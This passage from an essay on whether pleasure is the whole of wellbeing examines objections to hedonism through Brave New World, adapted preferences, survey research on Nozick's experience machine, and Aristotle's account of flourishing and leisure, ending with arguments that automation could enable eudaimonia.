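A novel presents all its horrors together, so we can't tell from a reader's disgust which of them caused it. We can find out more by removing them one at a time.

If the hatchery gave every embryo enough oxygen and machines did the Epsilons' work, nobody would damage a child's brain to fit it for a job. A hedonist would welcome the change, but she would have more trouble explaining what was wrong before. Mond claims that the people at the bottom are happier than the people at the top. If he is right, she has to say that the missing oxygen did the Epsilons no harm. She could doubt him because a stunted mind misses most of the pleasures available to a healthy one, but her objection would then depend on how much pleasure Epsilons actually feel.

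Even without castes, the World State would still ban books, exile dissenters and spray rioters. A hedonist about wellbeing can object that the rulers act wrongly in doing this, but a hedonistic utilitarian can object only if it reduces total pleasure. If banning *Othello* keeps a million people calm and frustrates one reader, the utilitarian must support the ban. She might hope that happy people would be hard to control. In *Totalitarian*, Pearce argues that poor serotonin function goes with low social status, so people with better serotonin function would probably submit less readily to authority. He concedes that the argument isn't decisive and that properly controlled human studies are lacking.

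If Mond unlocked his safe of banned books, disbanded the police and allowed anyone to leave, very little would change. Hardly anyone would borrow *Othello*, because the nurses taught them to fear books before they could talk. The remaining objection is that these people are content only because somebody made them so.

### Contentment by design

Philosophers and economists call a milder form of this problem adapted preferences. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, took the title of *Sour Grapes* (1983) from the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's wants have shifted, without his noticing, to fit what he can get. Elster asked why a society should aim to satisfy people's wants if a lack of options may have shaped those wants.

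The economist Amartya Sen raised the same difficulty with measuring wellbeing by pleasure or fulfilled desire. In *On Ethics and Economics* (1987) he wrote about beggars, landless labourers and dominated housewives who learn to take pleasure in small mercies because they have no hope of more. A government that judged their lives by how contented they were would badly underestimate their deprivation.

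A hedonist has a good reply to Sen's examples. The beggar may tell an interviewer that he can't complain, but he is still cold and hungry for much of the day. A moment-by-moment total of his pleasure and pain would include plenty of pain, and the hedonist would expect his life to contain more pleasure if he had a house and enough to eat. Because he has adapted, people who ask him how he is think he is better off than he is.

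This reply doesn't work for Huxley's Deltas, whose conditioning leaves no hidden misery to discover. Suppose a Delta has 60 units of pleasure a day. A hedonist can say that the hatchery harmed him if he would have had 80 with a healthy brain and a free upbringing, but she has to say that it benefited him if he would have had 50. Many people think it harmed him in both cases, so they disagree with hedonism itself and not only with the way Mond runs his state.

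Their difficulty is explaining how conditioning differs from bringing up a child. Mond remarks that everyone goes through life inside a bottle of some kind, and all parents shape what their children want. Elster thought it mattered whether a person had been free to want something else. Another test is whether a preference would survive the person's learning where it came from. If Marta learned that she loves the cello because her father played it every Sunday, she would probably go on loving it. A Delta who learned that electric shocks had made him afraid of books might lose his fear. But he might not care if the nurses had also conditioned him to approve of conditioning, so the test is least useful for the most thoroughly conditioned people.

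### Shallow pleasures and dependence

Suppose that children grow up without conditioning and, as adults, freely choose soma and the feelies. The objection is then that their pleasures are trivial. A follower of Mill can accept this objection, because Mill ranked some pleasures above any amount of others. A follower of Bentham can accept it only if people would enjoy something else more.

In *Philistine*, Pearce agrees that most citizens of Huxley's *Brave New World* are more like happy pigs than an unhappy Socrates, but he doubts that happiness has to exclude great art. Mond, a World Controller in the novel, gives confused reasons for excluding it. He tells the Savage that people couldn't understand *Othello*, but also that he bans beautiful old things because people might be attracted to them. His argument that tragedies need social instability applies only to writing new ones. Happy people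 could still enjoy existing tragedies, as comfortable audiences do now.

Suppose the citizens have Shakespeare, close friends and anything else they deeply enjoy, while machines feed them and nobody remembers how the machines work. This is the situation in Forster's story, and a hedonist can object to it as strongly as anyone. If there is a 1% chance each year that the machines fail for good, they have a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of still running after a century. Someone who cares only about total pleasure should be willing to give up quite a lot of it now for spare parts and people who can fit them. She should also worry about who owns the machines, since the owners could threaten to turn them off.

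If the citizens learn to repair the machines and could feed themselves in an emergency, their society is more or less the same as Marta's city. Some readers will then have no objection, but others will still feel that these people lack a purpose.

Charles McCormick raises a different worry in *Universal Utopia. An Oxymoron?*, a reply to Pearce. He grants that everyone might share the technology of happiness, that it might never be used to prop up the social order, and that it might deliver all it promised, but he objects that social change often comes from unhappy people. Those who feel wonderful whatever happens may retreat into private worlds and fail to notice when someone else is being mistreated. Pearce hopes to engineer more empathy along with the bliss, but McCormick sees no inherent reason why better technology would stop people from overlooking one another. A hedonist can take this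 objection seriously only as long as there is suffering left to notice. McCormick also believes that manufacturing human beings devalues them, but he admits that he can't defend this by logic or science, and a hedonist has no reason to accept it.

The order of removal affects the results of this exercise. Soma is much more sinister when a policeman sprays it than when a free adult takes it at a party, so a critic who removed the drug first would probably blame it for too much of the horror.

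### Pearce's complaint about the novel

Pearce also challenges the argument's first premise as it applies to Huxley. In *Things Go Wrong* he argues that the World State fails, by its own standards, to make everybody happy. Bernard Marx, an Alpha, resents almost everyone. His friend Helmholtz Watson writes slogans and feels sure he could write something better. The director of the hatchery suffers public humiliation. The Deltas riot when they lose their soma ration, and people who were reliably happy would not need soma for bad days. A hedonist can therefore call the World State a poor society simply because it contains too much unhappiness.

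In *False Happiness*, Pearce adds that nobody is entitled to judge every possible drug-based civilisation by one fictional drug, soma. Huxley implies that happiness from a pill must be false, but Pearce asks why moods shaped by natural selection should be any more authentic. He prefers gradients of bliss to the blankness of soma and expects future people to feel more awake than anyone does now.

Pearce is right that Huxley did not describe a society of maximum pleasure. But the unhappy characters Pearce can point to are mostly Alphas, who are a small part of the population, and readers tend to like them. Suppose Huxley had cured Bernard's resentment and given Helmholtz a real enthusiasm for slogans. The city would contain more pleasure, but it would seem worse to many readers. So unhappiness can't be the main thing that repels them, even if it gives a hedonist a reason to criticise Mond.

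### Why happiness makes poor fiction

Another reply is that readers recoil because happy societies make bad stories. Mond partly makes this point when he tells the Savage that contentment has none of the glamour of a struggle against misfortune. George Orwell developed it in a Christmas essay for the socialist weekly *Tribune*, which he signed John Freeman (1943). He thought Dickens could describe the Cratchits' Christmas dinner convincingly because the family was usually hungry, whereas writers who tried to describe permanent happiness had all failed. Hardly anyone wanted to live in H. G. Wells's utopias, even though they had abolished war, dirt and disease, as everyone would wish. Orwell found the virtuous horses in *Gulliver's Travels* dreary. He thought that even the Christian heaven, as writers usually described it, attracted nobody, although preachers could describe hell convincingly.

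Orwell compared the inventors of utopias to a man with toothache who thinks that happiness consists in not having toothache. He suggested that people cannot describe happiness, and perhaps cannot imagine it, except by contrast with something worse. He moved between two versions of this claim. If it is about writing, it explains the revulsion without showing that anything is wrong with a happy society. If it is about happiness itself, then nobody could enjoy endless pleasure. He also concluded that socialists should aim at human brotherhood and let happiness come as a by-product.

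Pearce rejects the idea that happiness requires contrast. He points out that people with chronic depression or pain don't need spells of happiness to know that they are suffering. If misery can last without relief, it isn't obvious that joy has to be interrupted to last. His comparison doesn't prove that pleasure works like pain, though, and the hedonic treadmill is some evidence that pleasure is harder to sustain than pain.

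In *Serious Stories* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on advanced AI, considered the argument that every good life must include some pain, because a world in which nothing goes wrong contains no stories worth reading, and nobody would want to live in a world they wouldn't want to read about. His main reply was that the best story and the best life meet different standards. A life is no emptier for lacking the dangers, such as assassination attempts, that make a story exciting. He also suggested that stories may need striving more than suffering.

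He suggested another reason great stories are so often tragic. A torturer can make someone feel terrible in seconds, but nobody knows how to make a person feel equally good with the same effort. Writers have to exaggerate feelings for readers to feel them at all, so they can convey pain but mostly fail to convey happiness. If that is right, even an accurate novel about Pearce's future would make it sound flat.

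Yudkowsky was drawn to a world that still had broken legs and broken hearts but no broken people, though he admitted he might prefer it to a world without pain only because it was a smaller change. The explanation from storytelling is also incomplete, because it accounts for boredom better than for horror. Readers find Swift's horses tedious, but Huxley's Deltas disturb them, in good part because of the electric shocks.

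### How much happiness people ask for

The two studies in *How Much Is Enough in a Perfect World?* (Hornsey, Bain and colleagues, 2018) asked people about their preferences without telling them a story. The studies had 2,392 and 6,239 participants, who were asked what level of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health, self-esteem, longevity and intelligence they would choose for themselves if they could have any level they liked. Economists and philosophers often assume that people would choose the maximum.

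According to Briefly's *How Much Happiness Is Enough in a Perfect World?*, a second-hand summary of research in a reported 27 countries, most people preferred about 70–80% of the maximum for goods such as happiness, health and freedom. Hornsey and colleagues found that people in what they call holistic cultures, which place more emphasis on contradiction, change and context, wanted less of all seven goods than people elsewhere. This difference disappeared when the question was about an ideal society rather than an ideal self. Collectivism probably doesn't explain the gap, according to Medical Xpress (2018), which quotes Hornsey as saying that people's ideas of perfection "embrace both light and dark".

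These answers count against a purely literary explanation, because participants chose less than the maximum even though no plot had made happiness look dull. They also fit the BBC poll in which most people turned down a harmless happiness drug. But it isn't clear what 75% of complete happiness means. One person might mean feeling wonderful three days out of four, and another might mean feeling fairly cheerful all the time. Some may have chosen less because they expected to get bored, a reason a hedonist would accept. People can also want less than the maximum without finding the maximum horrible. The studies show that many people don't aspire to as much pleasure as possible, but hedonists don't claim that people always want what is best for them.

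### How much "it looks dystopian" proves

The revulsion is still some evidence that such a future would be bad, but its strength depends on how often people would also recoil from good futures. Yudkowsky argues in *Eutopia is Scary* that a much better future would make present-day people uncomfortable precisely because it was better. Suppose, for illustration, that people recoil from nine in ten bad futures and from six in ten good but unfamiliar ones. Someone who thinks a future is equally likely to be good or bad, and then finds that it repels her, should raise the chance that it is bad only from 50% to 60%. The revulsion is weak evidence unless good futures provoke it much less often than bad ones.

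Unease about a society of contented people is more useful as evidence when we know what provoked it. A reader of *Brave New World* who feels sick at the electric shocks is reacting to harm done to children, and almost any moral view can explain why that is wrong. If she imagines the society without the shocks, the castes and the police, and its cheerful soma-takers still make her uneasy, her unease is better evidence against hedonism. But it is weaker evidence that the society is bad at all, because she is now judging a place unlike any that people have lived in.

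Revulsion also fades. The New Atlantis, a journal of technology and society, criticises the futurist George Dvorsky for arguing that *Brave New World* is no longer the terrifying dystopia it used to be, now that some of its techniques are commonplace. Dvorsky might say that people have learned the techniques are harmless, while his critic might say that they have simply got used to them, as Elster's fox got used to having no grapes. Deciding who is right would require looking at what the techniques have done to people, because revulsion could fade in either case.

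Pearce thinks that present-day minds are too gloomy to judge a happy future fairly. McCormick asks how, in that case, Pearce overcame his own gloom. A citizen of the World State in Huxley's *Brave New World* can't judge her society fairly either, because nurses conditioned her as a child to approve of it. Mill would have asked people who had tried both kinds of life, but the two in Huxley's novel disagree. The Savage comes to London from the reservation and is disgusted. His mother, Linda, who grew up in the World State and spent years stranded on the reservation, comes back and takes soma until it kills her.

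## The experience machine and what people say about it

The experience machine, a thought experiment from 1974, is a cleaner test of hedonism than *Brave New World* because it keeps the pleasure, removes the coercion and lets each person decide for herself. For more than thirty years, most philosophers thought it had refuted hedonism. Then a few researchers surveyed people and found that their answers depended a good deal on how the scenario was described.

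### Nozick's offer

The philosopher Robert Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagined neuropsychologists who could stimulate a person's brain so that she seemed to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book, while she was really floating in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. She chooses two years of experiences at a time from a large library, then comes out for ten minutes or ten hours to choose the next two years. While she is in the tank, she thinks it is all really happening. Nozick asked whether she should plug in for life.

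Nozick ruled out some easy reasons for refusing to plug in. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs the user to stay outside, and the user is to ignore who will service the machines. A few moments of distress beforehand shouldn't deter anyone from a lifetime of bliss. In a second version, from 1989, friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines, the user forgets having entered, and an optional random device supplies surprises. Nozick asked whether life in the machine would be the best possible life, or tied for best, not just whether it would be better than a life of torture. It would have to be best or tied for best if nothing mattered except how life feels from the inside.

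Nozick thought people would refuse, and gave three reasons. They want to do certain things, not just experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, but someone who has floated in a tank for decades is neither brave nor cowardly. And they want contact with a reality deeper than anything human beings can build. He then imagined further machines to meet these objections. A transformation machine could first make the user brave, but he was sure that nobody would use it and then climb into the tank. A result machine could bring about whatever the user would have achieved in the world. Nozick found it disturbing that such machines live people's lives for them.

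By 1989 Nozick's main objection to the machine was that it cuts people off from reality. He described a man who is proud of his art and happy in his family. The critics only pretend to admire his work, his wife has affairs and his children detest him, but he never finds out. Nozick thought few parents would want such a life for a child, however good it felt. The man wants his family to love him, not just the pleasure of believing that they do, and he is pleased because he thinks they love him. Marta, who enjoys her machine teacher's false praise of her cello playing, is in a milder version of his position.

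Nozick also thought people want contact with reality because it is good, and denied that it is good for them only because they want it. He objected to spending a whole life in the machine but allowed that a short spell might be pleasant or even instructive.

### From a refusal to a conclusion

It is tempting to turn the refusals into a proof. Weijers and Nicholls (2018) give one version in a talk on the subject:

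1. If hedonism were true, the vast majority of reasonable people would plug in.
2. The vast majority of reasonable people would not plug in.
3. Therefore, hedonism is false.

The argument is valid, but a hedonist can reject its first premise. Her theory is about what is good for people, and people often turn down what is good for them, such as a visit to the dentist. Another version of the argument says that most reasonable people value reality as well as pleasure, so reality must be good for them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that this doesn't follow, since most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't care about it isn't necessarily making a mistake.

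A better argument is based on what best explains the refusals. The machine offers much better experiences than ordinary life, yet most people prefer reality even when told to ignore their duties to others. According to the argument, the best explanation is that they value reality for its own sake, and the best explanation of that is that reality is good for people. If so, pleasure is not the only thing that is good for them.

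Either inference could fail. People might refuse for reasons unrelated to reality, which is what most of the experiments investigate. Or they might care about reality although it does them no good in itself. The philosopher Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that a desire for pleasure lies behind all other desires, including the desire not to plug in. That is close to the old claim that people ultimately want only their own pleasure, and the refusals look like a counterexample to it. A hedonist can more modestly claim that people learn to care about the truth because false beliefs about what is safe to eat or whom to trust usually end in misery, and that they may go on caring about it even in an imaginary case where it can't make them happier.

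A desire theorist seems to have a simpler reply, because plugging in would frustrate most people's desire to live in the real world. However, some people say they would gladly plug in, and on the desire theory the machine would be good for them. Anyone who thinks life in the machine is a poor life for everybody needs a different theory.

### Refusals that break the rules

Dan Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, tested whether people do refuse the machine. In August 2012 he surveyed four first-year university classes, two in marketing and two in philosophy, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 scenario, 66 (84%) preferred reality.

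He also asked them why. About a third of those who refused (34%) gave a reason that the story excludes, such as that the machine might not work or that they had responsibilities to others. Philosophers call this *imaginative resistance*, the failure to accept part of a story one has been asked to imagine. It is not evidence against hedonism, because a hedonist would also avoid a machine that might break down and leave her miserable.

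Trained philosophers also resist the thought experiment's stipulations. Bramble objected in 2016 that artificial intelligence was too primitive to imitate a friend's conversation and facial expressions, although Nozick stipulates that the machine does this perfectly. Others have worried that the person who wakes up inside with altered memories would be somebody else. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the thought experiment assumes she survives, though Nozick encouraged this worry by calling plugging in "a kind of suicide".

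By contrast, a woman who refuses because she wants to write a novel, and not merely to seem to write one, has accepted every detail of the offer. Nozick's argument depends on refusals like hers. Some refusals are harder to classify. Weijers attributed 10% of them to overactive imagination, including some from students who found the machine scary or unnatural, but the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing. Another 9% of refusers thought it would be depressing to come out every two years. Their reason is consistent with the 1974 rules, but it is a concern about pleasure that a hedonist would share.

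Imaginative resistance weakens Nozick's result but doesn't reverse it. If we exclude all three groups and assume they don't overlap, roughly 31 refusals remain against 13 acceptances, so about 70% of the remaining students still chose reality. Some of those who accepted may have broken the rules too, and Weijers warns that people sometimes make up their reasons afterwards.

Philosophers can't rely on their own judgement instead of the students', either. Guido Löhr tested philosophers and laypeople in 2018 and found imaginative failures among 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the laypeople. For example, one philosopher said he couldn't plug in because his girlfriend would be sad. The philosophers' answers to different versions of the story were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople's.

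### Living in the machine already

*Status quo bias* is an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes experiments in which students received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. Only about 10% swapped when given the chance. In another study, electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. About 60% in each of two groups preferred the combination the researchers had labelled as their current one, and only 6% wanted the other group's. People seem to care about twice as much about avoiding a loss as about making an equal gain.

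Nozick's offer requires a person to give up her entire life, so status quo bias could explain the refusals. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a *reversal test* for such cases, which makes the rejected option the status quo. People who refused the machine because they value reality should still choose reality if they already live in the machine.

In *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that someone had connected them to an experience machine by mistake (the story is quoted in McConnell Center's *a response to experience machine*, 2022). They could stay connected and forget being told, or return to their real lives. He gave each version of the story to 24 students. When real life meant a maximum-security prison, only 3 of the 24 (13%) chose it. When it meant being a multimillionaire artist in Monaco, half did.

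The prison result is weak evidence of status quo bias, though it is often cited as such. Someone who values reality can still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell, and Nozick had set aside comparisons with dire alternatives. The Monaco result is more surprising, because that life is both real and delightful. Hedonism and Nozick's view both seem to imply that people should leave the machine for it, yet half the students stayed. But that half was only 12 people, and De Brigard didn't give any group Nozick's original story for comparison.

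The philosopher Basil Smith objected in 2011 that De Brigard's samples were too small and his procedure unclear. He also thought the reversed story changed something besides the status quo, since a person who leaves the machine loses everyone she knows. Smith then surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries, using a story that stressed having to start life again in reality. Of these people, 71% chose to stay in the machine, compared with 59% in De Brigard's most similar version. So the reluctance to leave isn't limited to students, but Smith's version also suggests that some people stay because of their relationships, a reason that need not be irrational.

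Smith doubted that any survey could settle the matter, because people filling in a form are not in the state of mind of someone who really has to choose. This is a good reason not to treat their answers as predictions, but a weaker reason to ignore them as judgements of value, since people may think more clearly about what is good for them when they don't face the real choice.

### What should Boris do?

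Weijers tried to remove the distortions one at a time. His "Self" scenario offered readers a place in a machine, in new wording meant to prevent irrelevant worries. In "Stranger", readers had to say what would be best for a man named Boris. In "Stranger NSQ" (no status quo), Boris discovers he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Since both lives are equally familiar to him, neither is the status quo. Of the 77 students who read this last scenario, 54.5% said Boris should choose the machine, while only 16% of those given Nozick's original offer accepted it.

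In *Experience Machine Experiments* (2018), Weijers divides a total shift of 40 percentage points into three steps: 16 points for the new wording, 12 for judging on behalf of a stranger and 12 for removing the status quo. The evidence is weakest for the last step. In 2011, support for the machine rose from 48% in the Stranger scenario (45 of 93) to 60% without a status quo (75 of 124), a difference of borderline statistical significance. The corresponding difference in the 2012 surveys seems to have been well within what chance could produce. But thinking about a stranger already weakens status quo bias, because readers aren't giving up their own lives, so the second step may include some of that bias's effect.

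The majority was also small, at 54.5% of 77 people, and with a sample that size the true figure could easily be anywhere from 43% to 66%. Weijers concludes only that this version gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism. Hedonism implies that the machine is clearly better for Boris, so hedonists still have to explain why 45% of the students disagreed, even after Weijers had removed the biases he could identify.

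### Real friends and improved copies

Weijers next tested Smith's point about relationships. He told 140 American adults, recruited online, about a machine that would give them enhanced versions of all their favourite people, and 42% said they should accept a place. He told another 101 that their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and could never be reached again, and 68% of this group said they should accept.

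Weijers infers that reality loses much of its value for people once their friends are no longer in it. That is plausible, but it also gives Nozick a new argument. The machine's copies would seem at least as good as the originals, so on hedonism nobody loses anything by swapping them. If some people refused the first machine because they wanted to keep their actual friends, they must think that actual friends are better for them than charming copies. In his earlier article, Weijers called such a preference irrational because the experiences would be the same or better. But that assumes that only experiences count, which is the point in dispute. (Others may have refused because they felt guilty about leaving, though the survey told them to consider only themselves.)

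Nozick considered a machine that gave everyone the same illusion, so that friends could share it. He thought this would be less objectionable but still bad, because people want contact with reality as well as each other's company.

Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested offers meant to be less artificial and disruptive than being wired to a machine. In their study, 29% accepted the machine, while 53% accepted a pill that gave them pleasant experiences. Tanks and electrodes may put people off, but the pill also removes a large part of Nozick's objection because it leaves a person's contact with the world mostly intact. If Marta took it, she would feel much better while talking to her real friend in her real kitchen. Hindriks and Douven also tested a pill that improves a person's overall functioning. It should appeal even to people who accept all of Nozick's reasons,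 since it would help them do things in the real world.

### When both lives are equally happy

Rach Cosker-Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that even people who send Boris to the machine may not be hedonists. They may think that pleasure and reality are both good for him, but that the pleasure he would gain outweighs the loss of reality. For example, if the machine offered him 100 units of pleasure, and a real life offered 40 units of pleasure plus 30 for being real, he should take the machine. Cosker-Rowland calls this view *pleasure-weighted non-hedonism* and finds support for it in De Brigard's results, because more students chose reality when their real life was in Monaco than when it was in prison. But hedonists would show the same pattern, since life in Monaco is also more pleasant than life in prison.

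Cosker-Rowland rewrote the story to isolate the value of reality, making Boris exactly as happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people online. This time 73 (90%) chose the real life. Seven of the other eight had apparently ticked the wrong box or believed, contrary to the story, that the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

The survey had no box for "equally good", which is the answer a hedonist should give. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a severe flaw, but Cosker-Rowland had already answered the objection. Participants explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. People with no preference should also have split about evenly between the two boxes.

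Weijers and Nicholls raise a more serious difficulty, which they call the *freebie problem*. Let p be the probability that reality is good for people in itself, and r the amount of good it would do Boris. Since the two lives are equally pleasant, choosing reality has an expected benefit of p × r, which is positive as long as p is above zero. Even someone who is 99% sure of hedonism should therefore tick "real life", because it might do Boris some good and would not make his life less pleasant. The same argument works against other theories. A desire theorist choosing between two lives with equally fulfilled desires would be foolish not to choose the more pleasant one.

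Most respondents in Cosker-Rowland's survey wrote that reality matters in itself, which suggests that they weren't just hedging. If their explanations are honest, they hold an anti-hedonist view, but the survey can't show whether they would give up much pleasure for reality.

Philosophers have made similar comparisons without surveys. Crisp compares a woman who is a novelist and scientist with a counterpart who has exactly the same experiences in a machine, and most readers think the counterpart's life is worse. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply that readers may just admire the first woman more because her discoveries help other people. Eden Lin's version removes one such distraction by supposing that nobody depends on the person in the machine or cares about him, but it still has the freebie problem.

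### How strong the objection is now

The experience machine does not refute hedonism or the broader view that only mental states matter, though Weijers found twenty-eight scholars who had treated it as doing so. A large share of refusals to plug in rest on reasons that have nothing to do with valuing reality, and changes to the scenario that ought to be irrelevant can turn a large majority for refusing into a roughly even split.

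Some of the objection survives, because many people still choose reality after we discard the answers that break the thought experiment's rules, and almost everyone does when they would lose no pleasure by it. A hedonist can put this down to bias, or to a habit of caring about truth that usually makes people happier. Either explanation may be right, but she has to defend it without appealing to common opinion. The surveys are moderate evidence that pleasure is not the only thing that is good for people, but much weaker evidence that contact with reality is worth giving up a great deal of pleasure.

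In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) still defends a bolder position, arguing that status quo bias and risk aversion may explain the refusals and citing Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. The experiments don't establish the title's claim, because showing that people refused the machine for bad reasons only removes some of the evidence that reality matters. Second Life is also an odd example, because its users know they are in a virtual world and spend their time with other real people, so they keep much of the contact with reality that Nozick's machine takes away.

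### If somebody built one

Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, thinks that people may face Nozick's choice in the not too distant future. Daily Philosophy's *Simulating Pleasure* more confidently predicts that virtual reality and drugs will together produce fully immersive experiences soon, although consumer devices reach only a couple of the senses. Greater familiarity with the technology might change people's answers. In Weijers's 2018 survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had recently felt depressed were more likely to say they would accept a place in the machine. Weijers tested many variables without correcting for how many he tested, so these links may be due to chance.

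If human effort were no longer needed for any practical purpose, some of Nozick's more artificial stipulations would come true. Machines would maintain the tanks and look after anyone's children, so responsibilities to others would be a weaker reason not to plug in. At present, even a hedonistic utilitarian has a reason to stay outside, because she could create more pleasure by persuading two other people to plug in than by plugging in herself. She would lose that reason if machines could do the persuading.

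People are much less willing to recommend bliss for everyone. In 2021 Inglis asked participants at a Chinese university to imagine every sentient being plugged into a machine that gave a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world. Only 5.3% thought this a good future that we should desire, far fewer than the 42% who accepted a machine full of friends and adventures. Participants may have been judging humanity's future morally rather than judging how well each life would go. Some may also have pictured boredom or addiction, which would be imaginative resistance again.

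With opinion so divided, a government that put everyone in machines, or banned them, would impose on many people a life they consider worse. It could instead let each person choose, but if status quo bias is as strong as De Brigard thinks, the result would depend heavily on where people started. If one city offered machines to adults, and another raised children in them and let them leave at eighteen, most people in both cities might keep the life they already had, even if the two populations cared equally about reality.

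Each person's choice would also affect other people's. In Weijers's survey, support for plugging in rose from 42% to 68% when everyone's family and friends had already plugged in. If two of Marta's closest friends entered machines, she would have less reason to stay out, and if she followed them, her nephew would have less reason too. A city could empty in this way even if most of its residents would have preferred everybody to stay.

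## Flourishing as the alternative to pleasure

Some people refuse the experience machine because they want to do things, not just feel as if they were doing them. Eudaemonists build a theory of the good life on that preference, and most start from Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics*.

### The function argument

Aristotle, in *Nicomachean Ethics, Book I*, observes that medicine aims at health and shipbuilding at a ship, and asks what a human life aims at. Most people would answer *eudaimonia*, which translators render as "happiness" or "flourishing", but they disagree about what it is. His own account, in chapter 7, goes roughly like this:

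1. If something has a function, its good lies in performing that function well, as a flute-player's lies in playing the flute well.
2. Carpenters have a function, and so do eyes and hands. It would be odd if a human being as such had none.
3. The human function must be peculiar to human beings. Plants also feed and grow, and horses also perceive, so it has to be activity that uses reason.
4. To perform a function well is to perform it with the virtues, or excellences, that belong to it.
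5. So the human good is activity in accordance with virtue, over a complete life.

Using reason here includes judging how much to lend a friend or when to stand one's ground, as well as doing philosophy.

Critics have attacked almost every step. An eye has a function because it serves a body, but it isn't obvious what a whole person serves. The philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out in *Morality* (1972) that making fire and killing things for fun are also unique to humans, yet nobody proposes either as the goal of life. And sharpness makes a knife good without benefiting the knife, so an account of what makes someone a good human being may not show what is good for her.

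Philippa Foot gave the best modern reply in *Natural Goodness* (2001). Living things, unlike knives, can thrive or fail to thrive, and we judge whether they are thriving by how their kind lives. A wolf that eats from the kill without joining the hunt is defective as a wolf. This account makes sense of thriving in wolves and oak trees, but it is less convincing for people, who can ask why they should live as their kind usually does.

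Aristotle believed that the gods reason better than people do, and he still thought reason the best thing in a human being. His theory therefore needs reason to be central to human life rather than unique to it, so the arrival of a cleverer machine doesn't take the human good away. This does weaken the third step. If reason is not peculiar to human beings, his method of elimination would rule it out along with growth and perception, and nothing would be left.

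### Pleasure as the bloom on an activity

Aristotle argues in Book 10 of the *Ethics* that flourishing is an activity. If it were a disposition, someone could flourish while asleep all their life. Olympic judges likewise crown people who compete, not the strongest people in the crowd. On this view, an engineered good mood of the kind Pearce proposes would not in itself be a good life, though Pearce expects it to make people more active.

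Pleasure still matters on this view. When someone with keen sight looks at something beautiful, her enjoyment accompanies the seeing rather than following it as a separate reward. According to *Book 10*, pleasure completes an activity as a further end that comes with it, like the bloom of youth on people in their prime. In book VII, Aristotle had come closer to identifying pleasure with unimpeded activity. Scholars have long disputed whether the two accounts are compatible, and *Aristotle on pleasure and energeia* (2020) treats the later one as a development in his thinking.

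If pleasure belongs to an activity in this way, pleasures differ in kind as activities do, and a single scale for all of them looks much less plausible. The pleasure people take in geometry makes them better at it, while pleasure from another activity distracts them. Aristotle remarks that flute-lovers can't follow an argument when they hear someone playing, and that theatre audiences eat more sweets when the actors are bad. On his account, wireheading is an attempt to have pleasure without the activity it belongs to.

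The same part of the *Nicomachean Ethics* contains a short precursor to the experience machine. Aristotle says nobody would choose to keep a child's mind for life, however much he enjoyed what children enjoy. The example shares a weakness with Nozick's, since people may refuse because a permanent child would depend on others, rather than because they rank thought above pleasure.

Aristotle denies that a happy life could consist of amusement. People do seem to choose amusements for their own sake, and tyrants, who can do as they like, spend their free time on them. But he thinks tyrants are poor judges because they have never experienced better pleasures. He also finds it absurd to work and suffer all one's life in order to be amused. In his view, people need amusement because they cannot work continuously, and they relax so that they can return to activity.

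That argument works only if people have to toil. In a post-work society nobody would suffer for the sake of amusements, because machines would supply them free, and people who weren't tired wouldn't need them for rest. Aristotle also argues that a slave can enjoy bodily pleasures as much as the best of men, yet nobody would call a slave happy. A hedonist can answer that slaves are unhappy because their lives contain so much pain. Aristotle's remaining claim is that some activities are better than others because they use better parts of a person, which a hedonist denies.

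### Leisure, rest and play

In modern English, leisure is the time left over after work. The Greek word *scholē*, from which "school" comes, had a more demanding meaning. When Marta worked as a hospital pharmacist, she rested halfway through a shift by drinking coffee so that she could carry on. In the evening she played cards to unwind, the kind of play Aristotle approved of as a medicine for tired people. On Sundays she read about the history of plagues because she wanted to understand them. Only the reading was leisure in Aristotle's sense.

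In book VIII of the *Politics*, Aristotle says that leisure is better than occupation and is the end for which people work. He argues that busy people are pursuing something they don't yet have, whereas happiness is an end already reached, so it belongs to people at leisure. On this view, freedom from work is a condition of the good life, and anyone who regards it as a threat has mistaken work for the purpose of life when it is only preparation for leisure.

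But free time alone is not enough. Aristotle thought it disgraceful for people to show excellent qualities in war and then be no better than slaves in peace. He blamed Sparta's lawgivers, who had trained their citizens only to fight. *Leisure* (2024) describes Aristotelian leisure as an achievement that requires moral and intellectual virtue, enough material goods and a political community that cultivates it. Huxley's Irish, who filled their extra hours with soma, did not have leisure in this sense.

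### Why an Aristotelian might welcome automation

Siapka (2023), in *AI-driven Automation as a Pre-condition for Eudaimonia*, applies this thinking to AI, arguing that mass automation is desirable because it would help people to flourish and to engage in leisure. Many participants in the debate about the future of work instead fear the loss of work, which they see as valuable in itself. Siapka then asks what her view implies for existing law, drawing on virtue jurisprudence, a school of legal theory that judges laws by whether they promote human excellence.

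On this view, flourishing consists of activities worth doing for their own sake. These require time and freedom from worry, but most adults spend much of their time earning a living. If machines did that work, people would be free to pursue these activities. Siapka (2024), in *AI and the Future of Work*, says this depends on automation increasing both productivity and shared prosperity. She responds to critics who call the idea utopian by arguing that short-term reforms need an ideal to aim at, and that workers who can't imagine an alternative will accept worse conditions.

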